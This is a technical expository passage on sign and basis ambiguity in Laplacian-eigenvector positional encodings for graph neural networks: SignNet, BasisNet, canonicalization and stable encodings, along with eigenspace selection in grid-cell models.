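With random flips, the eigenvectors did not help the last two networks. SignNet helped all four, and its best error was 0.084, compared with 0.090 for the best earlier positional encoding in the comparison. When Lim and colleagues removed the φ(−v) term from the GatedGCN version, the error rose from 0.121 to 0.148. So part of the gain came from exact invariance and part from processing each eigenvector separately.

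These results provide little evidence about rotations, because SignNet handles only signs. If an eigenvalue repeats, SignNet processes whichever eigenvectors the software returned, one at a time, and its output can change when the basis rotates.

### BasisNet and the projector theorem

For repeated eigenvalues, Lim and colleagues designed *BasisNet*, which takes the projector VVᵀ of each eigenspace as input in place of the eigenvectors. The projector is the same for every orthonormal basis, so the output is too. They also prove that this costs nothing in principle: every continuous function h of one eigenspace's basis that satisfies h(VQ) = h(V) for all orthogonal Q has the form

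h(V) = φ(VVᵀ)

for some continuous function φ.

The proof for orthonormal bases starts with two bases V and W that have the same projector. They span the same eigenspace, so W = VQ for some orthogonal Q and h(W) = h(V). Therefore h depends only on the projector, and we can define φ(VVᵀ) = h(V). To show that φ is continuous, we take a sequence of projectors converging to VVᵀ and choose an orthonormal basis for each. The entries of these bases lie between −1 and 1, so some subsequence of the bases converges to a basis W with WWᵀ = VVᵀ. Along this subsequence, h converges to h(W) = φ(VVᵀ). By the same argument, every subsequence has a further subsequence with the same limit, so the whole sequence of values converges to φ(VVᵀ).

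The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but a practical network may be unable to compute it. BasisNet must also reorder its output to match any reordering of the nodes. To approximate every function that does this and ignores the choice of basis, it would need intermediate arrays whose size grows as nⁿ for n nodes. The practical version uses only vectors and matrices, and Zhang, Zhao and Maron describe its performance as generally unsatisfactory in *On the Expressive Power of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* (2024).

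Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Stable, Globally Expressive Graph Representations with Laplacian Eigenvectors* that methods based on inner products can lose much of the positional information in the eigenvectors. The inner products are the entries of VVᵀ, which by the theorem retain everything an invariant function can use, so any further loss must come from how a particular network processes them. Zhou and colleagues instead treat the rows of V as a cloud of points and apply networks designed for three-dimensional shapes, which learn their own rotation-invariant features.

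### What invariance costs

Every invariant method loses some of the information in an eigenvector. Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2023) prove in *Expressive Sign Equivariant Networks for Spectral Geometric Learning* that if an automorphism maps one node to another, any basis-invariant encoding gives the two nodes the same value.

The proof combines two facts from earlier. An automorphism P maps each eigenspace to itself, so PV = VQ for some orthogonal Q. Let f(V) be the list of encodings, one for each node. Basis invariance gives f(VQ) = f(V). Rearranging the nodes must rearrange the encodings in the same way, so f(PV) = Pf(V). Putting these together,

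Pf(V) = f(PV) = f(VQ) = f(V).

The automorphism leaves the list of encodings unchanged, so any two nodes it exchanges have equal encodings.

On a ring, some automorphism carries any node to any other, so an invariant encoding gives every node the same value and contains no information about position. The ring's projector entries, however, depend on the number of steps between two nodes. Twelve months on a ring therefore share one node value but have seven pair values, for separations of zero to six months.

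SignNet can appear to be an exception to this result, for example when its absolute-value version is applied to the slowest waves on the ring of months. In a basis where the cosine peaks at January, January has the encoding (0.408, 0) and February has (0.354, 0.204). If the cosine peaks halfway between the two months, both have the encoding (0.394, 0.106). The graph allows both bases, so the difference between the months in the first basis comes from the software's choice of basis.

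### Link prediction and sign equivariance

The loss of position matters for predicting missing edges. Lim and colleagues' 2023 paper gives the example of a graph with two symmetric parts. Nodes u₁ and u₂ occupy matching places in different parts. A third node w is close to u₁, so a link from w to u₁ is more plausible than one to u₂. But u₁ and u₂ have the same invariant encoding, so a predictor that compares only the two endpoints' encodings gives both links the same probability. The smoothest non-constant eigenvector contains the missing information, since it is positive on one part and negative on the other.

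A *sign-equivariant* network preserves this information. Flipping the sign of an input eigenvector flips the sign of the corresponding output column. Each node i then has a vector z_i whose signs are arbitrary but consistent across the graph. To score a possible link, the predictor multiplies z_i and z_j entry by entry. A flip changes the sign of both factors, so it cancels in the product.

For example, on a ring with an even number of nodes, the alternating eigenvector (1, −1, 1, −1, …) has a simple eigenvalue. A sign-invariant network must give every node the same encoding, so the encodings can't distinguish one pair of nodes from another. A sign-equivariant network can pass the eigenvector on unchanged, and the product of two entries is −1 for neighbours and 1 for nodes two steps apart.

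Sign equivariance is easy to define but restrictive for linear layers, because such a layer can only transform each eigenvector separately. Lim and colleagues therefore multiply each entry by a sign-invariant factor. For a single node, they use

f(v) = v × g(|v|),

where v contains the node's entries in all k eigenvectors, g is an ordinary network with k outputs, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The first factor preserves the signs, while the second lets the eigenvectors affect one another.

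To test this design, they copied a random graph of 1,000 nodes and added 1,000 random edges within and between the two copies, so that each node had a near-equivalent in the other copy. The score is the probability that a model ranks a true link above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Erdős–Rényi graphs, a standard type of random graph, the sign-equivariant network did best, while SignNet and a message-passing network without positional information both failed completely. The table gives the scores for a second type, Barabási–Albert graphs, in which a few nodes have very many links.

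| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Message passing with constant features | 0.705 |
| SignNet | 0.707 |
| Inner product of raw eigenvector entries | 0.597 |
| Network applied to entrywise products of raw eigenvectors | 0.651 |
| Sign-equivariant network | 0.773 |

The invariant models do fairly well here, probably because the number of links a node already has is informative by itself. Raw eigenvectors do worse even though they preserve the signs, so position alone is not enough. The sign-equivariant model had a smaller advantage on CLUSTER, a benchmark for predicting each node's community, where it scored 78.2%, compared with 77.4% for both SignNet and the same network with no encoding.

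Sign equivariance does not solve the problem for repeated eigenvalues. A basis-equivariant network would need to satisfy f(VQ) = f(V)Q, so that its outputs rotate with the basis. Lim and colleagues left such networks to future work. The final comparison would again use pairs of nodes, because the inner product of two nodes' vectors does not change when both rotate.

Shao, Käfer and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Level Automorphism in GNNs*, measured more directly how much symmetry hurts performance. Their measure is the rescaled share of edges that a message-passing network without node features cannot distinguish from at least one other edge. On an eight-node ring, it is 1. When it reached 0.88 on their synthetic graphs, message-passing networks scored up to 15% below a model that does not use message passing. Their own network deletes some edges at random during training to break the symmetry.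 Deleting one edge of the eight-node ring leaves a path of seven edges, in which the middle edge is unique and the other six form mirror-image pairs.

The edges of a ring are equivalent, so giving them equal scores is correct. But giving all pairs of nodes equal scores is an error, because nodes two steps apart are related differently from nodes four steps apart.

### How much projector-based networks can distinguish

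The eigenvalues and projectors of a Laplacian together determine the whole graph, since L is the sum of each eigenvalue times its projector. But a network also has to recognise the same graph when its nodes are listed in another order, and practical networks that do this fail to distinguish some graphs. Researchers use the *Weisfeiler–Leman tests* to measure which graphs a network can distinguish. The basic test, 1-WL, starts with all nodes the same colour and repeatedly gives each node a new colour based on its current colour and those of its neighbours. It distinguishes two graphs if, at any step, some colour occurs more often in one graph than in the other. Message-passing networks can distinguish exactly the graphs that this test can. The stronger 3-WL test colours triples of nodes.

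Zhang and colleagues studied a general network whose features for each pair of nodes are the eigenvalues and the pair's entry in every projector. It distinguishes strictly more graphs than 1-WL and strictly fewer than 3-WL. It fails, for example, on the fifteen Paulus graphs from earlier. The matrix A of each one satisfies the same quadratic equation (apart from a term in J), so every projector is a combination of I, A and J. The projector for the eigenvalue 2 has entries 0.48 on the diagonal, 0.08 for adjacent nodes and −0.12 for non-adjacent ones. Every node in all fifteen graphs therefore has the same collection of entries, even in the two graphs with no symmetry, and the network cannot tell the nodes or the graphs apart.

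BasisNet is weaker still because it processes each eigenspace separately. Zhang and colleagues prove that it cannot always recover even the number of steps between two nodes. The entry (i, j) of Aᵏ counts the walks of length k from i to j, so the distance is the smallest k for which this entry is not zero. In terms of the projectors P_θ of A,

(Aᵏ)_ij = sum over eigenvalues θ of θᵏ P_θ(i, j).

To compute this sum, a network has to combine the entries for the same pair across all eigenspaces. BasisNet reduces each projector to one list of node features before combining them, so it can no longer match the entries for each pair.

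*Homomorphism Expressivity of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* (2025) determines exactly when networks based on eigenvalues and projectors can distinguish two graphs. They can do so if and only if some pattern from a family called parallel trees occurs more often in one graph than in the other. An occurrence is any mapping of the pattern's nodes to the graph's nodes that sends edges to edges.

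Some of these difficulties remain even when no eigenvalue repeats, as Hordan, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025) prove in *Spectral Graph Neural Networks are Incomplete on Graphs with a Simple Spectrum*. They construct two different sets of six eigenvectors on twelve nodes, with distinct eigenvalues and no symmetry, that Zhang and colleagues' network cannot distinguish.

The failure depends on zeros in the eigenvectors. If some node r has a non-zero entry in every eigenvector, we can choose each eigenvector's sign so that r's entry is positive. Dividing the product v(r)v(j) by v(r) then gives v(j), so the products with r determine all the coordinates. Such a node must exist whenever the eigenvectors contain fewer zeros in total than there are nodes, and the network can then distinguish any two such graphs. In the counterexample, every node has a zero in two of the six eigenvectors, so no such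 node exists. Hordan and colleagues prove that sign-equivariant updates, which let nodes pass their signed coordinates to one another, can distinguish the two cases.

### Keeping only the leading eigenvectors

These results assume that the network receives every eigenspace, but engineers often keep only the first few to save computation. Flora, Black and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* that the network may then fail to distinguish graphs that even the 1-WL test can tell apart. This can happen even if the number of eigenspaces kept grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

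Their illustration uses two graphs of forty nodes, each arranged as a row of four groups of ten. Both graphs connect each node to its counterpart in the next group. The first graph also connects each node to the nine others in its group. The second splits each group into two halves of five and, within the group, connects each node only to the five nodes in the other half.

Both graphs are products of a four-node path with a smaller graph, so each eigenvalue is the sum of one from the path and one from the smaller graph. The path's eigenvalues are 0, 0.586, 2 and 3.414. Any eigenvector that varies within a group has an eigenvalue of at least 10 in the first graph and at least 5 in the second. The four smallest eigenvalues therefore come from the path alone, and their eigenvectors are constant within each group. The two graphs have identical leading eigenvalues and projectors, but counting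 neighbours distinguishes them, because a node in an end group has ten neighbours in the first graph and six in the second.

Truncated encodings based on short walks have the opposite weakness. Walks shorter than a quarter of a ring's length cannot distinguish that ring from two separate rings of half the length, because they are too short to reach the same node from both directions. The projector for eigenvalue 0 can distinguish them. Flora and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of encodings, which did better than any single kind in their experiments on real data.

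*Eigenbasis-Independent Learnable Spectral Positional Encodings for Directed Graphs* (Wang, 2026) instead uses functions of the graph's matrix, which can be computed without eigendecomposition. On a symmetric matrix, such a function gives every eigenvector of a repeated eigenvalue the same weight, so it cannot favour one basis. The encoding also includes random vectors called probes. A single draw of these can give equivalent nodes different values, so the encoding respects the graph's symmetry only on average over draws.

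### From graph encodings to concepts

This work suggests checking a claim about feature geometry by replacing V with VQ for each repeated eigenvalue, flipping the signs of the other eigenvectors, and seeing whether the claim still holds. "March is as close to April as June is to July" passes because it compares inner products, but "March is high on the first component" fails. For the years, where every eigenvalue is simple, "1750 is positive on the first component" fails, but "1750 and 1950 have opposite signs on it" passes. On a ring, the claims that pass are about relations between concepts. On a less symmetric graph, claims about a concept's distance from the centre can also pass, as they do for the corners of a grid, but claims about its coordinate along an arbitrary axis never do.

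Researchers can still use coordinates in the middle of an argument, as a sign-equivariant network does, as long as they compare concepts in the same coordinates at the end. The result on truncation also means that two sets of concepts can have the same leading components but differ in which concepts are close neighbours, so a plot of those components cannot show that their full similarity graphs agree.

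Unlike a graph network, a trained language model does not need to ignore the orientation of its learned representations. A graph network's positional encodings are eigenvectors that software computes afresh for every graph, so the network has to give the same answer whichever signs and basis the software returns. A trained language model computes the same vector for March each time it runs on a given context, and training has fitted the later layers to that vector.

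In a 2022 experiment, Lim and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the surface texture of a single three-dimensional model of a cat, using eigenvectors of its surface as inputs. A network that always received the same eigenvectors scored 34.25 on a standard measure of image quality, where higher is better. Flipping the eigenvectors' signs at random during training reduced the score to 23.15. The first network could safely rely on the arbitrary signs because there was only one surface, with one fixed set of eigenvectors.

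The months in a trained model are in much the same position. Graphs given in a model's prompt may be an intermediate case, because the model builds a new representation of each one while its later weights stay fixed.

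## Choosing one standard basis, and why no rule is continuous

Networks that are invariant to eigenvector signs and bases give every node of a ring the same encoding. Another option is to keep the eigenvectors as coordinates and use a fixed rule to choose one standard set before training. In *Laplacian Canonization*, Ma, Wang and Wang (2023) work out which eigenvectors such a rule can choose uniquely.

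The rule must not depend on the order in which a file lists the nodes, which excludes the convention of making the first non-zero entry positive. The sum of the entries doesn't depend on that order, but on a connected graph every non-constant eigenvector of L sums to zero, so making the sum positive cannot fix their signs. Lim and colleagues tried choosing the sign that gives the positive entries the larger sum of squares. In MOLPCBA, a collection of about 438,000 molecules, this produces a tie for 13.5% of the eigenvectors.

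### Maximal Axis Projection

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, *Maximal Axis Projection* (MAP), looks first at the nodes where the eigenvectors are largest. For a single eigenvector it works as follows:

1. Group the nodes by the absolute value of their entries, with the largest first.
2. Add up the entries in the first group. If the sum is not zero, choose the sign that makes it positive.
3. If the sum is zero, try the next group. If every group sums to zero, leave the eigenvector unsettled.

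A path of three nodes has the eigenvector (0.408, −0.816, 0.408). The middle entry is the largest in absolute value, so MAP flips the sign to make that entry positive. The path's other non-constant eigenvector is (0.707, 0, −0.707). The entries for the two end nodes form the first group and sum to zero, and the middle entry is also zero, so MAP does not fix the sign.

No rule that uses only the eigenvector could do better. If every group sums to zero, each positive entry can be paired with a negative entry of the same size. Swapping the entries in each pair turns u into −u, so u and −u differ only in how we number the nodes.

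For an eigenvalue of multiplicity m, MAP uses the projector VVᵀ:

1. Group the nodes by their diagonal entries in VVᵀ, with the largest first.
2. Take the vector that is 1 on the first group and 0 elsewhere, and project it onto the eigenspace. Rescaled to length 1, this projection is the first basis vector.
3. Repeat with the second group, but project onto the part of the eigenspace perpendicular to the first basis vector. Continue in this way until there are m vectors.

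For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 6, 9) has the eigenvalue 0 twice, and its eigenspace contains every vector perpendicular to (1, 2, 3). The diagonal entries of the projector are 0.929, 0.714 and 0.357, so each node forms its own group. Projecting (1, 0, 0) onto the eigenspace and scaling the result to unit length gives the first basis vector, (0.964, −0.148, −0.222). The second must be perpendicular to the first and as close as possible to (0, 1, 0), which gives (0, 0.832, −0.555). A program will reach the same two vectors from any starting basis of this plane.

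The method fails if there are fewer than m groups or if one of the projections is zero. Both problems occur on symmetric graphs. On a ring, all diagonal entries are equal, so there is only one group. On the 4 × 4 grid, the eigenvalue 0.586 has three groups, which would be enough for two vectors. But the entries at the four corners sum to zero in every vector of the eigenspace, so the first projection is zero.

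### Why symmetric graphs defeat the rule

Any rule that ignores the numbering of the nodes would fail in these cases, not only MAP. Its result, like an invariant encoding, must be one that every automorphism leaves unchanged. A basis can meet this condition only if the automorphisms leave every vector in the eigenspace unchanged.

When symmetry forces an eigenvalue to repeat, some automorphism always moves vectors within its eigenspace, so no rule that respects the symmetry can choose a basis. Such a rule also can't choose the sign of a simple eigenvalue's eigenvector if an automorphism flips it. On a ring of twelve months, for example, shifting by one month flips the sign of the alternating vector. Ten of the other eigenvectors belong to repeated eigenvalues, so the constant vector is the only one of the twelve that the rule can choose.

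MAP fails on some eigenvectors only because it does not use the graph's edges. For example, the four-node path has the eigenvector (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), whose entries sum to zero and all have the same absolute value. MAP cannot determine its sign, but a rule that also used the edges could make the entries at the end nodes positive.

MAP does much better on molecules. The table gives the percentage of eigenvectors that it could not settle in three collections.

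| Collection | Sign unsettled | Basis unsettled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZINC | 2.46 | 1.59 | 4.05 |
| MOLTOX21 | 3.04 | 3.31 | 6.35 |
| MOLPCBA | 2.24 | 7.37 | 9.61 |

MAP thus resolves the ambiguity in more than 90% of the eigenvectors in each collection, and for most of these the only ambiguity is the sign. Fewer than 5% of the distinct eigenvalues in MOLPCBA are repeated, but they account for most of MAP's failures there.

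On ZINC, GatedGCN had an error of 0.120 with MAP and 0.121 with SignNet. Removing MAP's sign rule raised the error to 0.131, but removing its basis rule raised it only to 0.122, which is within the variation between runs. The basis rule did matter in a test that Ma and colleagues designed for it. They built ten random weighted graphs whose first three eigenvectors shared an eigenvalue, and trained a network to recognise each graph after changes of node order and basis. The network was right 84% of the time with MAP but only about 10% with SignNet, which is no better than guessing.

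*Weisfeiler-Leman Is Incomplete on Simple Spectrum Graphs, so Canonicalize Them* (Hordan, Dym and Seppelt, 2026) gives a rule, PRiSM, that covers every graph whose eigenvalues are all distinct. PRiSM chooses the eigenvectors' signs and the order of the nodes together, so it can put (1, −1) and (−1, 1) into the same standard form, but that form no longer records which node was positive. For repeated eigenvalues, the paper offers only a heuristic.

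### An eigenvector that returns with the opposite sign

Word counts differ slightly from one sample of text to another, so a useful rule should also be continuous, meaning that a small change in the matrix causes only a small change in the chosen eigenvector. No rule can do this for every matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (cos t, sin t) and (sin t, −cos t) has eigenvalues 1 and −1 for every t, and (cos(t/2), sin(t/2)) is an eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1.

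| t | First row of the matrix | Second row | Eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| π/2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.707, 0.707) |
| π | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 3π/2 | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.707, 0.707) |
| 2π | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

As t goes from 0 to 2π, the matrix returns to its starting value, but the eigenvector returns with the opposite sign. At each t, a rule must choose either this vector or its negative. A continuous rule cannot switch between them, so it would give opposite vectors at t = 0 and t = 2π. But the matrix is the same at both points, so any rule must give the same vector at both and therefore cannot be continuous.

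Every rule therefore jumps somewhere on the loop. "Make the first entry positive" jumps at t = π, where the first entry is zero. "Make the largest entry positive" jumps at 3π/2, where the two entries have equal size and opposite signs. The projector, however, equals half the sum of the identity and the matrix, so it changes smoothly and returns to its starting value.

The same thing can happen with the months if the links between neighbouring months are slightly stronger around two opposite times of year. When these are January and July, the smoothest non-constant eigenvector has its extremes there, and we can choose the sign that puts the peak in January. If the two times then move gradually forward, through April and October, until they reach July and January, the graph is the same as at the start, but the peak has moved to July.

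Both loops surround a matrix with a repeated eigenvalue, which for the months is the matrix of the perfectly even ring. If we could shrink a loop to a point without passing through a matrix with a repeated eigenvalue, the eigenvector would return with its original sign.

### The general theorem

*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves a general version for sets of points. Two arrangements of n points in d dimensions are equivalent if a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. A *canonicalization* is a rule that picks one arrangement from each class of equivalent ones. No canonicalization is continuous if n > d ≥ 1.

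In one dimension, the only reflection is a change of sign, and the theorem follows from the argument above. An eigenspace of multiplicity m gives each of the n nodes m coordinates, so n is larger than m unless the eigenspace is the whole space. The theorem covers all sets of points, but the argument also works for orthonormal bases alone. If one basis vector turns through 180 degrees, passing through a direction outside the eigenspace, while the others stay fixed, the eigenspace returns to itself but with a mirror-image basis.

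The condition n > d is exact, because Dym and colleagues give a continuous rule for the case with at least as many dimensions as points. Their rule is based on the square root of the Gram matrix. If the rows of W are the vectors of the twelve months, (WWᵀ)^½ is a 12-by-12 matrix whose rows have the same inner products as those of W, and it changes continuously with W. Each column corresponds to one month rather than to a wave. This gives the months a continuous standard form, but only by using twelve coordinates to describe a circle.

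The theorem guarantees that a jump exists, but the jump may be far from the data at hand. Dym and colleagues looked for one in a trained network that first rotates a three-dimensional shape into a standard position, by comparing pairs of slightly different shapes. When the shapes were nearly straight lines, which leaves the rotation about the line undetermined, their standard positions differed by 111% of their size on average. For ordinary shapes, the difference was 0.002%.

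Such jumps can also weaken theoretical guarantees about new data. According to *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026), the bound on a network's generalisation error with canonicalization is at best as good as with built-in invariance, and at worst no better than with no invariance. These are upper limits on the error and may not be tight, so actual performance may suffer less.

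### Averaging over several choices

Dym and colleagues avoid the jumps with *weighted frames*, which use several standard positions and average the network's outputs over them. Each position's weight falls to zero before the position becomes ambiguous.

For points in a plane, one can rotate the whole set so that the first point lies on the positive horizontal axis, then do the same for the second point, and so on. Near the centre, a small movement of a point can change its angle completely. The weight for each rotation therefore depends on that point's distance from the centre, relative to the farthest point, and is zero below some threshold. If f is the network, its output becomes

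sum over i of w_i × f(the points, rotated to put point i on the axis).

This output is continuous and does not depend on the original orientation. When the months are evenly spaced on a circle, all the distances are equal, so each month has weight 1/12.

The network has to process each rotated copy before we average the outputs. If we averaged the coordinates instead, each month's twelve rotated positions would average to the centre. A weighted frame therefore makes the network's averaged output about the months continuous, but it doesn't give the months standard coordinates.

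### Stable encodings

Weighted frames still need the right eigenspace, which is hard to identify when eigenvalues are nearly equal. BasisNet, for example, treats the eigenspace of a repeated eigenvalue as one plane, but those of two nearly equal eigenvalues as two separate lines. Suppose one edge of the month ring has weight 1 + ε. December's diagonal entry in the projector onto the smoothest non-constant eigenvector is 0.156 if that edge is December–January and 0.083 if it is January–February. The difference stays the same however small ε is.

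Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Expressive Positional Encodings for Graphs*, call this a "hard partition" of the eigenvectors and replace it with a soft one. Let the columns of V now be the first k eigenvectors, and let λ be the list of their eigenvalues. Their encoding, SPE, is

SPE(V, λ) = ρ(V diag(φ₁(λ))Vᵀ, …, V diag(φ_r(λ))Vᵀ).

Each φ is a learned function that turns the list of eigenvalues into a list of weights, and diag places these weights on the diagonal of a matrix. Each term is a weighted sum of the matrices vvᵀ, one for each eigenvector v. Reordering the eigenvalues must reorder the weights in the same way, so equal eigenvalues have equal weights and each sum does not depend on the choice of eigenvectors. A second network, ρ, turns the r sums into features for the nodes.

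To see what happens when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, take a smooth weight w(λ) and rearrange:

w(λ₁)v₁v₁ᵀ + w(λ₂)v₂v₂ᵀ = w(λ₁)(v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ) + (w(λ₂) − w(λ₁))v₂v₂ᵀ.

The first term contains the projector onto the whole plane, which a small irregularity barely changes. The second term depends on the unstable axes, but its coefficient is small because the two weights are nearly equal. For the ring with one heavier edge and w(λ) = exp(−λ), the coefficient has magnitude about 0.034ε, so it approaches zero as the ring becomes even.

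Huang and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let L and L′ be two (normalised) Laplacians, with their nodes matched as closely as possible by a relabelling P, and let δ be the remaining difference, the square root of the sum of squared entries of L − PL′Pᵀ. If each φ and ρ can change only at a limited rate, the difference between the two encodings, measured in the same way, is at most

a k^(5/4) √δ + (b k/γ + c) δ.

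The constants a, b and c depend on the networks, and γ is the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one left out. Gaps among the kept eigenvalues do not appear. On the month ring, γ is positive if we keep the constant vector and the first pair of waves. If we keep only one wave of that pair, γ is zero and there is no guarantee. If we keep all the eigenvectors, the term with γ drops out.

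The slowly changing functions that make SPE stable also give nearly the same weight to eigenvalues that are close but distinct. Huang and colleagues found that more stability helped on unfamiliar graphs but made it harder to tell graphs apart. *Path Laplacian Encodings for Directed Graphs* (2026) extends the method from nodes to edges. SPE is invariant to the basis, so it does not choose axes, and on an even ring it still gives every month the same features.

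### Putting January on the first axis

Concepts have names, so an analyst can use a rule that does not work for unlabelled graphs. For the months, the analyst could rotate each plot until January lies on the positive first axis, then reflect it if necessary so that April has a positive second coordinate. Plots from different models are then comparable, because any remaining differences come from the spacing of the months and not from the software's choice of basis.

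The convention provides no evidence about the network. January lies on the first axis in every plot because the analyst put it there, and April would lie there under an equally valid convention. Models are therefore guaranteed to agree on January's position, so their agreement is not a successful prediction.

The choice of reference concept also affects how errors appear. If January is the reference and a model places it 10 degrees away from its evenly spaced position, the convention makes January appear correct and shifts the other eleven months by 10 degrees. Procrustes alignment uses all the months, so it spreads the error more evenly. A concept near the centre is a poor reference. In the 4 × 4 grid's spectral embedding, the inner nodes are 0.19 from the centre and the corners 0.46, so the same small sideways displacement turns the axes more than twice as far if the reference is an inner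 node rather than a corner.

January's own angle in the plot depends on the convention. The angle between January and a neuron's reading direction, projected onto the plane of the months, is a property of the network and doesn't depend on the convention, because rotating the plot turns both by the same amount.

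## How non-negativity selects patterns inside an eigenspace

A rule that respects a graph's symmetry cannot choose a basis for an eigenspace when that symmetry forces the eigenvalue to repeat. But networks are often trained under other constraints, and some of these favour certain vectors in an eigenspace over others. The best-studied case comes from neuroscience. As a rat explores a room, a *place cell* in its hippocampus fires in one small area. A *grid cell*, in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex, fires at many points that form a hexagonal lattice, in which each point has six equally distant neighbours. Several models derive grid cells from the eigenvectors of place-cell activity, and they produce hexagonal patterns reliably only when they rule out negative values.

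### One neuron reading from place cells

Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, simulated an animal wandering through a square room whose opposite edges join, which makes the room a torus. A single output neuron took a weighted sum of the activities of 625 place cells. At each time step the weights changed by Oja's rule,

change in w_i = ε(ψr_i − ψ²w_i),

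where r_i is the activity of place cell i, ψ is the neuron's output and ε is a small step size. The first term strengthens the weights from place cells that are active when the output is high. The second keeps the length of the weight vector close to 1. Over many steps, the weights approach the leading eigenvector of the place cells' covariance matrix, which is the first principal component of their activity. Each place cell has a location, so we can draw the weights as a pattern across the room.

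The covariance of two place cells depends only on the displacement between their centres, so the eigenvectors are waves, as on any torus with this symmetry. The wave (m, n) has m cycles across the room and n cycles down it. The eigenvalues came in groups of 4 and 8, and the groups with the four largest eigenvalues had 4, 8, 4 and 4 members. Most of this repetition comes from the symmetry of the torus, but round place fields add some. Their overlap depends only on distance, so a wave's eigenvalue depends only on m² + n². The waves (5, 0) and (3, 4) therefore share an eigenvalue, which they generally do not in the torus's Laplacian.

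The leading group contains waves in two perpendicular directions. Every unit-length mixture w of these waves has the same variance wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix, so the learning rule does not favor any of them. Dordek and colleagues found that runs with different starting weights and paths through the room converged to different mixtures of the same four eigenvectors. The mixtures combined stripes in both directions and looked like square lattices.

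Most connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory. To imitate this, Dordek and colleagues reset any negative weight to zero, and the patterns became hexagonal. They measured the change with two scores, both based on a map of how well a pattern matches shifted copies of itself. Hexagonal gridness is the map's average correlation with itself after rotations of 60° and 120°, minus the average after rotations of 30°, 90° and 150°. Square gridness is the correlation after a 90° rotation, minus the average after rotations of 45° and 135°. The table gives average scores over about 1,500 simulations of each method.

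| Method | Weights | Hexagonal gridness | Square gridness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Unconstrained | 0.302 | 0.73 |
| Network | Non-negative | 1.07 | 0.073 |
| Direct PCA | Unconstrained | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Direct PCA | Non-negative | 1.13 | 0.1 |

"Direct PCA" means computing the first principal component from the recorded activity instead of training the neuron. With the non-negativity constraint, this problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always finds the best answer. Dordek and colleagues used three approximate algorithms, which climb from a random start to a local optimum. The network also reached hexagons when started from stripes or squares, so the result does not depend on a favourable starting pattern.

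Ordinary place cells, with a simple bump of activity, did not produce hexagons. Their activity is never negative, so equal weights on all of them give a large output and already satisfy the constraint. Dordek and colleagues obtained hexagons only after giving the input an average of zero. One way was to use a *difference of Gaussians*, in which a ring of negative activity surrounds each positive bump. This makes the eigenvalue of the constant pattern zero and gives the largest eigenvalues to waves of one particular length. The spectrum therefore determines the spacing of the pattern, and the constraint then selects the hexagonal shape. The spacing was proportional to the width of the place fields, at about 7.5 times that width.

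*Hippocampal Spike-Timing Correlations Lead to Hexagonal Grid Fields* (2017) describes the same division in a different learning model. Its linear theory predicts the spacing well, but whether stripes or hexagons form depends strongly on the requirement that weights stay positive.

### Why three waves do better than one or two

To see why non-negativity favors hexagons, suppose that all waves of one wavelength have eigenvalue λ and every other pattern, including the constant one, has eigenvalue zero. Let E be the space spanned by these waves. If w has norm 1, wᵀΣw is λ times the share of w's squared norm that lies in E. Without the constraint, w can be any pattern in E, which gives a share of 1. But every such pattern is negative somewhere, so a non-negative w must have a component outside E, which lowers its share.

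The simplest way to make a pattern non-negative is to add a constant. A single wave runs from −1 to 1, so it needs a constant of 1. The wave's mean square is ½ and the constant's is 1, so the wave's share of the total is ½/(½ + 1) = ⅓. The sum of two equal perpendicular waves can fall to −2, so it needs a constant of 2, and the waves' share is only 1/(1 + 4) = ⅕. Three equal waves at 60° to one another can line up so that their sum peaks at 3 but never falls below −1.5. They then need a constant of only 1.5, and their share is 1.5/(1.5 + 2.25) = ⅖.

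Replacing a pattern's negative values with zero works better than adding a constant. For a pattern f in E, this gives f₊, the non-negative pattern most similar to f. The cosine between f and f₊ is the length of f₊ divided by the length of f. The largest share that any non-negative pattern can reach is therefore the largest fraction of squared length that any f in E has in its positive values.

| Pattern f | Lowest and highest values | Share after adding a constant | Share of f₊ |
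|---|---|---|---|
| One wave | −1, 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Two perpendicular waves | −2, 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Three waves, peaks aligned | −1.5, 3 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Shifting a single wave by half a wavelength turns it into its negative. The sum of two perpendicular waves also becomes its negative when both are shifted this way. Positive values therefore account for exactly ½ of the squared length in both patterns. The three-wave pattern has tall, narrow peaks and broad, shallow troughs, so its positive share is larger. Dordek and colleagues proved the limit of ½ for stripes and squares. Their hexagonal example had a positive share of only about 0.51, so it understates the advantage of hexagons.

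Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, explain the selection in another way. They replace the strict constraint with a small penalty on negative values, and expand the penalty for a pattern g as

σ₀ + σ₁g + σ₂g² + σ₃g³ + …,

averaged over the room. The term σ₀ is the same for every pattern, and the next term affects only the constant part. The average of g² is fixed by the length of g, so it doesn't distinguish one pattern from another either. The cubic term is the first that does.

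We can represent each wave by an arrow, its *wavevector*, which points across the stripes and whose length is the number of cycles per unit of distance. The product of three waves averages to zero over the room unless their arrows, some of them possibly reversed, sum to zero. Three arrows of equal length sum to zero only if they form an equilateral triangle when placed end to end, so their directions are 120° apart. Reversing an arrow gives the same stripes, so the stripes are 60° apart.

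If the three waves have amplitude 1 and phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, with their arrows adding to zero, then

average of g³ = 6 × ¼ cos(φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃).

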